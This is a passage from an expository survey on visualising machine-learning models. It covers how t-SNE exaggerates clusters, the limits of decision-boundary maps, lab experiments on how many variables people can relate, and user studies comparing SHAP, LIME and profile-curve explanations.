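In the second dataset, all cases are nearly the same distance apart, so the clusters have almost disappeared. Yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same set of maps from either dataset.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that any clustered dataset has impostors, which are datasets with the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity but a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes. They built one from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was practically indistinguishable from the map of the original data.

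The impostor keeps the order of every cell's neighbours, from nearest to farthest. A t-SNE map can therefore correctly show which cells are closest to each other without showing how much closer they are. Independent noise in many features adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores that amount. This may help an analyst find faint groups, but the map cannot show whether the groups are faint.

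The same property makes t-SNE unstable when all the distances are nearly equal, which is common in high-dimensional data. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all one unit apart and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. t-SNE produced strikingly different pictures depending on the change. UMAP was also very unstable on these datasets.

A single extra point can do similar damage. They sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one at the overall mean. In so many dimensions, points are much farther from one another than from the centre (roughly 63 versus 45 if the standard deviation is 1 in every direction). The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the t-SNE map no longer shows the two clusters. The PCA map hardly changes, and UMAP is less affected than t-SNE.

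Outliers have the opposite problem. The shares in step 1 add up to one for every case, so even a case far from all the others gets neighbours, and t-SNE pulls it towards them. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in a finished t-SNE map of many points, the gap between one point and the rest is at most about 3.27 times the width of the rest (or 3.27 units, if the rest are less than one unit across). A gap that large would still make an outlier obvious, but in their experiments the gap seldom exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent cases in with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart.

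### When t-SNE clusters are real

Several earlier theorems are favourable to t-SNE. Uri Shaham and Stefan Steinerberger in 2017, Sanjeev Arora, Wei Hu and Pravesh Kothari in 2018, and George Linderman and Steinerberger in 2019 showed that if the data contain round, sufficiently well-separated clusters, t-SNE draws them as separate clusters. These results are consistent with the impostor theorem, which shows that clusters on the map do not guarantee clusters in the data. The earlier theorems also concern whole clusters, whereas Snoeck and colleagues ask about each point's neighbours.

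The favourable theorems may not apply to much real data. Bergam and colleagues report that Zhirong Yang and co-workers found in 2021 that several well-clustered real datasets did not meet the separation condition in Arora's theorem, and that t-SNE did not show their clusters faithfully even after reasonable tuning.

*On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (Calder, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to the quantity that t-SNE minimises when the number of points grows without limit, each point keeps only a small share of the data as neighbours, and the map is rescaled to match. In this limit, the quantity splits into two parts, attraction and repulsion. Attraction penalises stretching, but for large stretches the penalty grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the stretch. Repulsion rewards spreading the points out.

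Because the penalty grows so slowly, tearing the data adds almost nothing to it. Even when the data lie on a line and the map is also a line, one smooth map is optimal, but so are infinitely many torn ones. In a test with 2,500 points, a random start produced a map with many jumps. Starting with the points in their correct order still led to some jumps, and the final score was only about 0.3% worse than that of a nearly smooth map.

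When the data have more dimensions than the map, as they usually do, t-SNE has no best map in the limit of infinitely many data points. The proof cuts the data into k strips and slides them apart. As k grows, the repulsion term keeps falling while the attraction term stays below a fixed value, so a map with more cuts can always score better. This does not prove that maps of finite datasets never settle, but it removes one reason to trust a gap between two groups, since the limiting formula does not favour keeping a continuous dataset in one piece. The 2002 version of the method penalises stretching more heavily and does have a best map in the limit, though its clusters crowd together.

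### The dispute over usefulness

A sharp dispute over t-SNE and UMAP maps began in single-cell biology, where researchers routinely publish them. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued in 2023 that the maps severely distort distances, often misrepresent neighbourhoods and clusters, and are unreliable for exploring data. Jan Lause, Philipp Berens and Dmitry Kobak defended the maps in 2024 as useful in practice.

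Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The comparison by de Bodt and colleagues supports both sides, because it found that t-SNE preserves distances poorly but preserves neighbours better than its rivals do. The review is not neutral, since Kobak and McInnes are among its 21 authors, but its measurements support Chari and Pachter's view that nobody should read distances off such a map.

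The other part is that the reviewers regard a map as a way to come up with hypotheses, which the analyst must then test by other means. They say maps have revealed clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, as well as duplicated samples and wrong labels. They advise against clustering the points on a flat map or using one to support a definitive claim. If an analyst uses a map only to generate hypotheses, exaggerated clusters lead to some time wasted on false leads. The theorems are a much more serious problem for a paper that presents the map as its evidence. How often researchers do this is a question for audits of published work.

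### Decision-boundary maps

A projection shows how cases relate to one another but not what the model predicts between them. A decision-boundary map also shows those predictions for a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes. The software first projects the data onto a plane. For every pixel, including those with no data, it then constructs a full set of feature values that could belong there, runs the classifier on them, and colours the pixel by the predicted class. The borders between colours represent the classifier's decision boundaries.

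The first source of error is the projection, which may put very different cases on the same pixel. The second is the conversion of each pixel back into feature values, because infinitely many combinations could belong to one pixel and the software picks one. All the colours therefore come from a two-dimensional surface in the full feature space, and the map leaves out whatever the classifier does elsewhere. The third is that the constructed cases may be unlike any real ones, so the classifier has to extrapolate, as it does in a partial dependence plot with correlated features.

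The example model f = x1 + 3·x2·x3 shows how much the second error can matter. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when f is positive. A map uses x1 and x2 as its axes, and the software sets x3 to its average, zero. The interaction disappears, so f equals x1 at every pixel and the map shows a single straight boundary at x1 = 0. For the case x1 = 0.5, x2 = 1 and x3 = −1, f is −2.5 and the classifier answers "no", but the pixel has the colour for "yes". The colour is wrong for about 28% of all cases. Readers can easily check a map by comparing each real case's predicted class with the colour of its pixel.

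### Displays that keep every value

Some displays avoid these losses by drawing more than one point per case. In a parallel coordinates plot, each feature has its own vertical axis, the axes are side by side, and a line connects each case's values. A reader can recover every value from the line, and the prediction can have its own axis.

Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, object to PCA and t-SNE because their axes mean nothing to a doctor or a banker. They recommend General Line Coordinates, a family of displays that Kovalerchuk developed and that includes parallel coordinates. The axes can point in any direction, bend or overlap. One version splits the features into pairs. A case with the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 becomes the three points (0.2, 0.4), (0.1, 0.6) and (0.4,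 0.8), and arrows join them in order. The drawing preserves every value with half as many points as there are features.

This works well with one case or ten. For the bicycle data, with 17,379 hours and eleven features, parallel coordinates would need 173,790 line segments, most of which would overlap. Kovalerchuk and colleagues acknowledge that maps with one point per case have much less overlap.

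The order of the axes also matters, because relations between neighbouring axes are the easiest to see. Eleven features form 55 pairs, but one drawing can place only ten pairs on neighbouring axes, so showing every pair this way takes at least six drawings. A relation among three or more features may not be visible in any of these drawings.

In one of the survey's case studies, researchers plotted breast cancer data with nine features in paired coordinates. The lines for benign and malignant cases overlapped so much that the pattern was hard to see. An algorithm then searched different pairings, filtered the cases, and found a rule based on three rectangles that classified 93.6% of the cases correctly. A doctor can read this rule in terms of the original features, but would have had trouble finding it in the full plot.

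Kovalerchuk and colleagues also cite experiments in which people looked for patterns in data with 48 to 192 features. People did better with a star-shaped version of the paired display than with ordinary star plots or parallel coordinates. Kovalerchuk and a co-worker ran these experiments on his own method. The experiments compared complete displays, so they do not establish how many of those features a person can relate to one another at once.

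## Laboratory experiments on how many variables people can relate

A graphic can display far more variables than its reader needs to relate to one another. Patel, Baxter and Porat (2024), in *Toward Guidelines for Designing Holistic Integrated Information Visualizations for Time-Critical Contexts*, review 46 papers on visual design and describe a player card from a football video game. The card shows 12 things about a player, including his club, his position and six skill ratings. A fan can look up each one separately, whereas someone reading an interaction in a model has to work out how the effect of one variable depends on another.

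Scikit-learn's developers, like Belle and Papantonis, treat three limits as one when they write that human perception restricts plots to a few dimensions. A page has two axes, people see space in three dimensions, and a person can relate only a limited number of variables in one step of reasoning. Colour, extra panels or rotation may help with the first two limits, but not with the third.

Patel and colleagues report that a chart typically shows up to three variables, including the outcome, and that charts with four or more are harder to design and to learn from. They draw this from the design literature, so it mostly describes what designers do and recommend. Psychologists have tested how many variables people can relate.

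### Bar graphs with up to five interacting features

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were experienced in interpreting the kind of data used in the experiment. Each problem paired a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic, such as people's liking for different cakes, with an incomplete description in words. Participants had to complete the description to match the graph. Every feature had only two values, such as fresh or frozen.

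A description might start with a preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones, then state whether that preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. This is an interaction of two features. If the cakes also come with or without icing, the reader has to work out how much the preference changes between flavours for iced cakes, do the same for plain cakes, and compare the two changes. The model h = x1·x2·x3 has the same layers when each feature is either −1 or 1:

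- Raising x1 from −1 to 1 changes the prediction by 2·x2·x3.
- Raising x2 from −1 to 1 changes that effect of x1 by 4·x3.
- Raising x3 from −1 to 1 changes the result of the previous line by 8.

Each additional feature adds a line. The experimenters chose interactions because a reader has to consider all the features together, which makes the problem hard to split into easier parts. They also tried to keep the amount of material equal. They compared an interaction of three two-valued features, which needs eight bars, with a pair of two-feature interactions, because the pair also needs eight bars in total. Similarly, they compared one four-feature interaction with a pair of three-feature ones.

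The participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four interacting features than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. The University of Queensland's press release about the experiment, *How much information is too much information?* (2005), reports that their confidence also fell and that they made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" about the four-feature problems.

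Halford, Baker and colleagues conclude that people can process a structure of about four variables at most. They count the features but not the outcome, which is the height of the bars. The table adds the outcome, to match the way of counting variables in plots of models:

| Features that interact | Bars | Variables, with the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | Faster and more accurate than with four features |
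| 4 | 16 | 5 | Significant fall in speed and accuracy |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | Chance |

A heatmap of two features shows three variables, which is fewer than these experts could relate. Their limit is also somewhat higher than the three dimensions that Belle and Papantonis mention.

However, the description told participants which comparisons to make, whereas someone reading a plot of a fitted model doesn't know in advance which features interact. The problems were also simpler because their features had only two values, which cannot produce a curve that bends or levels off. The experiment therefore does not show how many features a person could relate when reading plots of a real model, and the number may well be lower for people with less practice.

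### The theory of relational complexity

The theory behind the experiment comes from Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*. They measure how difficult a step of reasoning is by the number of variables a person has to relate at the same time. For example, someone choosing a restaurant relates two variables, money and restaurant, if her choice depends only on how much money she has. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when she has plenty of money, she relates three. If hunger also makes her extravagant, but only when she is not really poor, she relates four. From research on reasoning, language and child development, they conclude that adults can relate about four variables at the same time, though they call this a soft limit.

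In this example the restaurant is the outcome, which also counts as a variable. Four interacting features and an outcome therefore make five variables, one more than the theory allows. The wording of the bar-graph problems may explain the discrepancy. The descriptions treated the preference for fresh over frozen cakes as a single variable, which merges the outcome with one feature. The other three features bring the total to four.

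The theory is about relating variables, which differs from remembering them. Someone adding 79 and 86 in her head has to store a partial result while she works on the next step, but only the numbers she is combining at that moment count towards the limit.

The theory also leaves out vision, which Halford, Wilson and Phillips regard as a specialised process with a higher capacity. A reader who recognises the saddle shape of an interaction at a glance may not be relating the features by deliberate reasoning, so the limit of four variables may not apply. The bar-graph experiment cannot show whether it does, because its participants had to match the graph to a description in words.

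People also get around the limit by combining variables or working in steps, as the theory's proponents accept. A cyclist might combine temperature and humidity into one variable, "mugginess", but she then can't say what humidity does on its own. Someone reading an additive model can take one curve at a time, so even with fifty features she never has to relate more than two variables, one feature and the prediction. The difficulty for a reader therefore depends much more on the order of the model's interactions than on the number of features.

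Pascual-Leone objected that combining and splitting variables are loopholes in the theory. Whenever people perform a task better than the theory predicts, its supporters can claim that those people combined some variables. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips reply that the structure of a task limits how far people can split it. If two factors interact, nobody can interpret either one alone. They add that the load depends on the most complex single step, so a long task can still be easy.

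They illustrate the reply with a puzzle. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? With Sunday as day 1, Friday as day 6 and tomorrow as x, the same problem is x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which gives x = 4, or Wednesday. The equation is easy because people already know the steps for solving it. The version in words is much harder because a reader has to grasp how all the parts fit together before planning any steps.

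This is a good reply for the bar graphs, where the descriptions forced participants to consider the features together. It is weaker when the reader knows a shortcut. For example, if every feature is −1 or 1, a product of features is positive whenever an even number of them are negative, so a reader who knows this rule can work out a product of ten features by counting minus signs. People can therefore understand some interactions among more than four features, and the researchers who proposed the theory agree that the load depends on how a person does the task. But an analyst can't expect the interactions in a random forest to follow such a convenient rule.

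### Main effects and interactions in four graph formats

Students who are new to interactions can struggle with only two features. In *Comparing the Efficacy of Static and Dynamic Graph Types*, Hood, Graber and Brase (2020) showed psychology undergraduates 48 graphs of three continuous variables, two predictors and an outcome. The graphs came in four formats:

- a flat scatterplot, with colour for one of the predictors
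- a contour plot, with colour for the outcome
- a static scatterplot with three axes, drawn in perspective
- the same kind of scatterplot with three axes, which the student could rotate.

The contour plot is the closest of these to a partial dependence heatmap. For each graph, the students had to decide whether it showed only main effects, only an interaction, both, or no relation. Random guesses would be correct 25% of the time. The students had read a short tutorial with two worked examples, and definitions of "main effect" and "interaction" stayed on the screen throughout.

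The students were fairly accurate at recognising main effects and graphs that showed no relation, but they struggled with interactions in every format. The static three-axis scatterplot made main effects significantly harder to detect, but not when students could rotate it. Rotation did not solve the problem with interactions. Hood and colleagues had expected the rotatable plot to give the best results overall, but it did not. They recommend replacing static three-axis scatterplots with flat or rotatable ones.

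Overall accuracy was above chance but poor, even though the analysis left out some of the weakest students. Of the 179 who took part, the researchers excluded 38 who finished in under five minutes, 11 who scored at or below chance, and two who completed too little of the study, leaving 128 in the analysis.

Two features and an outcome are well within the limit found in the bar-graph experiment, so the number of variables alone probably doesn't explain the students' difficulty. They had only just learned what an interaction was, and they had to find the pattern in a cloud of points or a coloured surface without a written description of what to compare.

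Participants had to name the type of relation, so the task did not test whether a reader can say how much a prediction changes with temperature on a humid day. Three of the four formats showed scattered data points, whereas a partial dependence plot shows a model's average predictions, which are usually much less noisy. Experienced analysts might also do better, and Hood and colleagues suggest testing researchers in quantitative fields.

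### Missing a relation among four bars

People can fail to notice something absurd even in a graph with four bars. One graph in *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph* (Boger and Franconeri, 2024) shows the heights of two children at ages 10 and 12, and one of them is shorter at 12 than at 10. In another, a phone's battery lasts longer on video calls than on audio calls, and in a third, a burger with fries has fewer calories than the burger alone.

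Each participant had a chance to study a graph's empty axes and labels, then saw the complete graph for 15 seconds and had to remember at least two interesting patterns. After the graph disappeared, participants described the patterns in writing. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed the improbable one, and excluded anyone who also claimed to have seen a pattern that wasn't there.

There were two versions of each graph. One placed the bars for the improbable comparison close together, and the other placed them farther apart.

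| Improbable relation | Bars in the graph | Missed when the bars were apart | Missed when the bars were close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery lasts longer on video calls | 4 | 58% | 32% |
| Larger meal has fewer calories | 4 | 54% | 24% |
| Child gets shorter | 6 | 46% | 13% |
| Child gets shorter | 4 | 44% | 0% |

In the first three rows, people missed the relation roughly two to three and a half times as often when the bars were apart. Each version of those graphs had 30 participants before exclusions. The last row comes from a follow-up that the researchers had not registered in advance, with 20 participants per version.

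Four bars form six pairs, not counting main effects or interactions. Boger and Franconeri argue that people extract these relations slowly, very few at a time and perhaps only one, much as they read the sentences of a paragraph. Layout affects which relations they extract first. In the written descriptions, participants mostly compared bars near each other.

The experiment is good evidence that layout matters, because participants found the same relation more often when its bars were close together. It is weaker evidence for a limit of one relation at a time, because someone could have perceived several relations at once and still missed the odd one. Boger and Franconeri base the lower limit partly on earlier models of visual perception.

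A limit of about one relation for vision is compatible with a limit of four variables for reasoning. The vision task measured what people notice in fifteen seconds of free viewing, while the problems about cakes and similar topics tested what experts could work out when a description told them where to look. If people see relations one at a time, those experts had to work out each interaction from separate comparisons while remembering the earlier ones. That would fit the participants' comment that everything fell apart and they had to go back.

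For plots of models, this suggests that an analyst should put what she wants to compare in one place. Szepannek and Lübke's curves for the credit model, for example, are in separate panels, one for each bank account status. Drawing them on shared axes might make the difference in steepness easier to notice. This is a guess, because Boger and Franconeri did not test curves, and an analyst can study a plot for longer than 15 seconds.

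Colour can also direct attention away from a pattern. Boger and Franconeri cite an experiment in which people watched the blue points in a scatterplot while the green points formed a dinosaur. With one second of viewing, 93% missed the dinosaur, and with two and a half seconds, 61% did. A reader who follows one colour in a SHAP dependence plot could likewise miss a pattern in another.

### A third spatial axis

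Three-dimensional maps have more room around each point for its neighbours than flat ones, but this helps only if people can see the neighbours. A cloud of points has no shading or solid surfaces to indicate depth, near points hide those behind them, and perspective distorts distances.

Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory (2013), in *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices*, compared flat and three-dimensional displays of 75 datasets in which every case belonged to a known class. They projected each dataset with up to four methods, including PCA and t-SNE. They drew each result as a flat scatterplot, a rotatable three-dimensional scatterplot, and a matrix of flat scatterplots for different pairs of axes, producing 816 displays.

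Two trained coders spent about 80 hours each rating how clearly each class stood apart from the others, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study used only two coders because a pilot with five participants had shown that the results depended strongly on the dataset and not on the viewer.

The flat scatterplot was often good enough, meaning that neither alternative separated the classes much better. When it was not, the most promising step was to draw another one using a different projection method. The matrices occasionally helped. Rotatable three-dimensional plots rarely helped and often made the classes harder to tell apart, even for artificial datasets that the researchers had designed to suit these plots.

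Sedlmair and colleagues had expected three-dimensional plots to do badly, and one of the two coders was the paper's first author. But the coders' ratings agreed closely, with a reliability score of 0.858 out of 1, even though one tended to prefer three-dimensional plots and the other preferred flat ones. The result is therefore unlikely to merely reflect one person's dislike of three dimensions.

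Earlier experiments with ordinary users, which Sedlmair and colleagues review, mostly also found that people read flat projections at least as well as three-dimensional ones. In one, Westerman and Cribbin found that people searched a flat map at least as well as a three-dimensional one, even when the flat map captured only 50–70% as much variance. But rotatable views often work better than flat ones for objects that are themselves three-dimensional, such as physical structures.

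Reading a plot of a model's predictions differs from separating classes because the reader has to relate two features to an outcome. Sedlmair and colleagues mention limited evidence, from an experiment with only six data points, that a third axis helps with questions that combine three variables. In a later experiment by Hood and colleagues, which used larger graphs, the third axis did not make interactions easier to recognise.

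Neither team tested the perspective surfaces that analysts use for partial dependence. Readers may judge depth better on a surface than among separate points, because a surface is connected and can be shaded. Finding out whether people read surfaces or heatmaps more accurately would require a direct comparison of the two using the same models.

### Learning to find the way in four dimensions

Graeme Halford's participants read bar graphs, and reasoning about five variables differs from finding one's way through space. His work therefore did not directly test his claim, quoted by the University of Queensland, that people could not understand a five-dimensional world. *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (Aflalo and Graziano, 2008) tested spatial ability by having five adults explore computer-generated mazes with four spatial dimensions.

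Each maze had four straight corridors at right angles to one another. A corridor could turn left, right, up, down, or in one of the two directions of the fourth dimension, called "hot" and "cold". The screen showed a view from inside the corridor, with red and blue tints to indicate hot and cold. At the end of the maze, the participants had to point straight back to the start, which they could no longer see. The program told them how many degrees they were off. Random pointing gives an average error of 90 degrees.

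The participants practised at home, typically for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. They could not simply memorise the answers, because the program picked each maze from a library of 100.

Someone can partly solve this task with ordinary spatial ability by ignoring the first corridor and pointing to the start of the second. If all four corridors have the same length, this gives an error of 30 degrees. In the actual mazes, a simulated player that used this strategy perfectly was off by 28 degrees on average. A second simulated player, which made errors as large as the first participant's in three-dimensional mazes, was off by 38 degrees. Only an error smaller than these would suggest that a participant could use all four dimensions.

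The first participant's error averaged 97 degrees in the first ten four-dimensional mazes, no better than chance. It dropped quickly over about 20 mazes, then stayed around 46 degrees until about the 140th. Three-dimensional ability could explain the improvement up to that point. Aflalo and Graziano conclude from the full experiment that people can learn the geometry of the four-dimensional mazes and point back accurately. In other four-dimensional virtual environments, some users learned to account for the extra rotations, but others did not.

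The maze results are evidence against a strict version of the claim that people cannot grasp more than three dimensions. But the five participants practised for weeks, with feedback after every attempt, so their results are weak evidence about what someone can grasp from an unfamiliar plot in a few minutes.

The dimensions of the mazes also differ from the features of a model. When a participant turns a corner, a corridor that ran in the hot direction can become one that runs straight ahead, and she has to keep track of how all four directions change places. A model's features, such as a loan applicant's age and salary, cannot be rotated into one another. The mazes also had no quantity that varied from place to place, as a model's prediction varies with its features. To point back to the start, a participant had to learn where the corridors led, but she did not have to work out how four features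 jointly affect an outcome.

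## User studies of people reading explanations of models

The laboratory experiments tested how many variables people can relate, but none included questions about a machine-learning model. In a user study, researchers show participants an explanation of a model and ask them what the model does, how much effort it took to read the explanation, or how much they trust the model.

The largest direct comparison described here favours relevance scores over plots, but its questions could be answered by reading the scores directly. A smaller study tested people on how predictions change, but it compared two kinds of plots, not plots with scores. It is therefore still unclear whether people given plots understand a model better than people given scores.

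### Early tests of relevance scores

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited novices from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk and showed them models that estimated home prices from either two or eight visible features. The participants were better at predicting the output of the two-feature models.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, looked for a similar advantage in a different task. They recruited 796 people from the same marketplace and showed them pairs of models that predict the price of Airbnb listings. Each model came with a bar chart of relevance scores, and participants chose which model would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Both were tested on New York listings, so the New York model was the right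 answer.

The scores came from SHAP or from the weights of two kinds of linear regression, ridge and lasso. A control group saw bars of random length. Some participants saw models with 19 numeric features, and others saw models with eight more features, most of them categories. This table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
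| Random bars | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

With 27 features, people who saw random bars did better than people who saw the real weights of a ridge regression. Dinu and colleagues suspect that some participants simply chose the model with the lower displayed error, which would have been correct in five of ten comparisons with 19 features and six of ten with 27. They found no evidence that the number of bars, from 1 to 19, made a difference.

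These results are a reason to distrust user studies without a control group, because people can get many answers right without using the explanation. They are weaker evidence about how well people understand scores, because a participant could read every bar correctly and still not know which model would do better in New York.

People can also answer from general knowledge. In a trial for *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) noticed participants relying on their existing beliefs about features such as the crime rate. So in the main study they labelled the five features of a house-price model F1 to F5. The 46 participants had experience in machine learning or data science. 22 saw SHAP scores, and 24 saw scores from LIME, a tool that fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one case. Participants studied three explained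 cases and then answered questions about a new one.

SHAP explanations were significantly harder to understand for cases near the border between two price classes. People predicted the model's output better when they also saw explanations of misclassified and counterfactual cases. Similarly, scores from a second case distinguished the example models f and g. Both groups in the study saw scores, so the study did not test whether a plot would have helped more.

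Harmanpreet Kaur and co-workers reported in 2020 that even data scientists misread both SHAP displays of relevance scores and the plotted curves of additive models.

### Six displays of one loan model

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared displays of relevance scores with plots of a feature's effect. Each participant, recruited online, saw one of six displays. After exclusions, 438 people remained, or about 73 per display. About three quarters of the participants in this comparison and its follow-up experiments were beginners in machine learning or had no knowledge of it.

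The model recommended whether to give an applicant a loan, based on age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. It was heavily biased, approving 24% of the men in a test set but only 1.4% of the women. Each participant worked through the same seven scenarios with one of these displays:

- **SHAP waterfall plot:** one arrow per feature, leading step by step from a base value to the prediction.
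- **SHAP force plot:** the same scores as coloured sections of a single bar.
- **LIME:** a bar chart of scores, with the predicted probabilities and a table of the applicant's values.
- **ELI5:** a table of scores with coloured rows.
- **Profile curves:** a separate plot for each feature, showing how this applicant's prediction would change if only that feature changed. For a numerical feature, this is a single ICE line. The full name is ceteris-paribus profile.
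- **Anchors:** a rule about a few features that keeps the prediction the same as long as it holds, with examples.

The first four display relevance scores, and the profile curves are the only effect plots. To measure comprehension, the researchers asked whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the prediction towards yes or no. Other questions measured how biased people thought the model was and how much they trusted it. The table shows the average totals over all scenarios:

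| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Profile curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who saw any of the four score displays understood the model much better by this measure than people who saw profile curves, but the questions suited scores. About two thirds of the LIME group's points came from saying which features pushed the prediction up or down, which is shown by the sign of a score. People who saw profile curves had to infer the direction from the curves. A tutorial taught them to judge a feature's importance by how much its curve rises and falls.

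Participants were not asked questions like the one from Jane's colleagues, about the salary at which the loan decision would have flipped. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that other questions might have suited the profile curves better, but they could not ask them because the score displays did not contain the answers. So the experiment tested only information that all the displays had in common.

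The question about the most important feature may also have been flawed. In the example model f = x1 + 3·x2·x3, with x1 = 1, x2 = 0.2 and x3 = 1, the Shapley values are 1 for x1 and 0.3 for each of the others, so x1 ranks first. But the prediction changes by 6 along the full profile curve for x2 and by only 2 along the curve for x1, so a reader who followed the tutorial would choose x2. Kaufman and colleagues listed the features in the same order of importance in every display, by default the SHAP order. If they also marked the answers by that order, some people who read the curves correctly may have lost points.

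A follow-up experiment suggests that the profile curves did badly mainly because they did not state the answers. When the researchers changed the curves so that pointing at one displayed the prediction and the size and direction of each feature's effect, comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations. Adding scores to the plot therefore helped people answer questions about scores. The experiment did not test whether people who already have scores would answer questions about how predictions change better if they also had a plot.

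### Why people trusted the profile curves

Of the six displays, the profile curves produced the highest trust and nearly the lowest comprehension. Across all participants, those who understood the model better tended to trust it less. The correlation was −0.28, so comprehension accounted for about 8% of the variation in trust.

Kaufman and colleagues attribute the link between higher comprehension and lower trust to the model's bias. In their analysis, each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.63 points of trust for each point of comprehension. After accounting for perceived bias, they found no significant link between comprehension and trust.

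Understanding a model does not have to reduce trust in it. In another experiment, the researchers used a display designed to be easy to understand. Some participants saw explanations of the biased model, and others saw explanations of a model trained to approve men and women, and younger and older applicants, at similar rates. Participants trusted the fairer model more, by 0.44 standard deviations. People who noticed the bias in the original model had good reason to trust it less.

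The trust ratings for the profile curves are therefore no evidence that people understood them. All six groups judged the same model, so the differences in trust cannot come from the model's behavior. The group that trusted it most also perceived the least bias, yet one of the profile plots showed how the prediction would change if the applicant's sex were different and everything else stayed the same. Many people may have overlooked this information or not known how to interpret it.

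The researchers also raised trust in the biased model by changing only the display. One group could open profile curves by pointing at a feature, while another saw a simpler version without numbered axes. The group with the curves perceived less bias (by 0.27 standard deviations) and trusted the model more (by 0.20), though their comprehension was slightly lower. The two displays differed in more than one way, so the curves may not have been the only cause.

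People also trusted the model far more when they expected it to give them a loan, or when they expected a refusal and thought that refusal would be right. The correlation between perceived and actual comprehension was only 0.33, so asking people whether they feel they understood the model is not a good substitute for testing them either.

The study has other limits. The model had only five features, and seeing sex among them may have led people to expect discrimination. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because it included sex and age. No group saw random explanations or none at all, so the comprehension totals do not show how many questions people could have answered without reading the display.

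### Effort and the shape of a curve

Kaufman and colleagues compared profile curves with other displays, but curves themselves also vary widely. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) investigated which properties make a curve seem hard to read. They used generalized additive models (GAMs), which have one curve per feature and no interactions between features.

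The researchers recruited 83 people online and kept the 57 who correctly answered all five questions on a test of reading line graphs. They selected 144 curves from 1,120 made by fitting three types of additive model to 20 real datasets, and removed labels that would have revealed the topic. Participants ranked curves by mental effort, chose the harder of two, and rated individual curves from 1 (very, very low effort) to 9 (very, very high effort).

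The best predictor of a curve's average rating was its number of kinks, meaning all the points where it changes from rising to falling or the reverse. The fitted formula is:

`perceived load = 1.724 + 1.377·ln(1 + number of kinks)`

Kruschel and colleagues apply the formula to three curves for the same feature, each from a different type of additive model. The curves have 4, 6 and 50 kinks, and their predicted ratings are 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. Because the formula is logarithmic, each additional kink raises the predicted rating by less. Going from one kink to two adds 0.56 points, while going from eleven to twelve adds 0.11.

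The formula accounts for 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings, compared with 73.2% for the number of kinks without the logarithm. Each average covers at least 12 people, and individual judgements are harder to predict. When participants had to choose the harder of two curves, the formula predicted 75.4% of their choices correctly and 15.6% incorrectly. It gave no prediction for the rest because both curves had the same number of kinks. The total length of the curve was slightly more accurate on this task, predicting 78.3% of choices correctly.

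The study's main weakness here is that it measured how much effort people thought a curve took, not whether they understood it. A preliminary analysis did find that more people misread values on curves with a higher predicted load. But participants saw each curve without context and never had to combine several features, as they would when explaining a model's prediction.

An analyst could use the formula to decide whether a simpler curve is worth a small loss of accuracy. If the kinks in a random forest's curve come from noise, removing them makes the plot easier to read without losing real information. But a bicycle company needs to see both rush-hour peaks and the dip between them. The formula gives a curve with only those three kinks a rating of about 3.6, and lowering the rating further would mean removing one of the peaks.

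### Conditional curves against heatmaps

A study by Gkolemis, Kavouras and colleagues (2026), *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, comes closer to testing whether people can read interactions. It turns the idea of regional plots into a type of model called CALM, which gives each feature several curves and uses conditions on other features to choose between them. For example, 8 am adds 246 bicycle rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

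The reader can work out the effect of a change by comparing two points on the same curve. Moving from 8 am to 10 am lowers the prediction by 353 rentals on a working day and raises it by 134 on a day off. This comparison is incomplete when a change in the hour also affects which curve applies to another feature. A dotted line marks each point where this happens. Crossing the line at 6:30 am, for instance, adds a further jump of 36 to 334 rentals, and the curve alone does not show its exact size.

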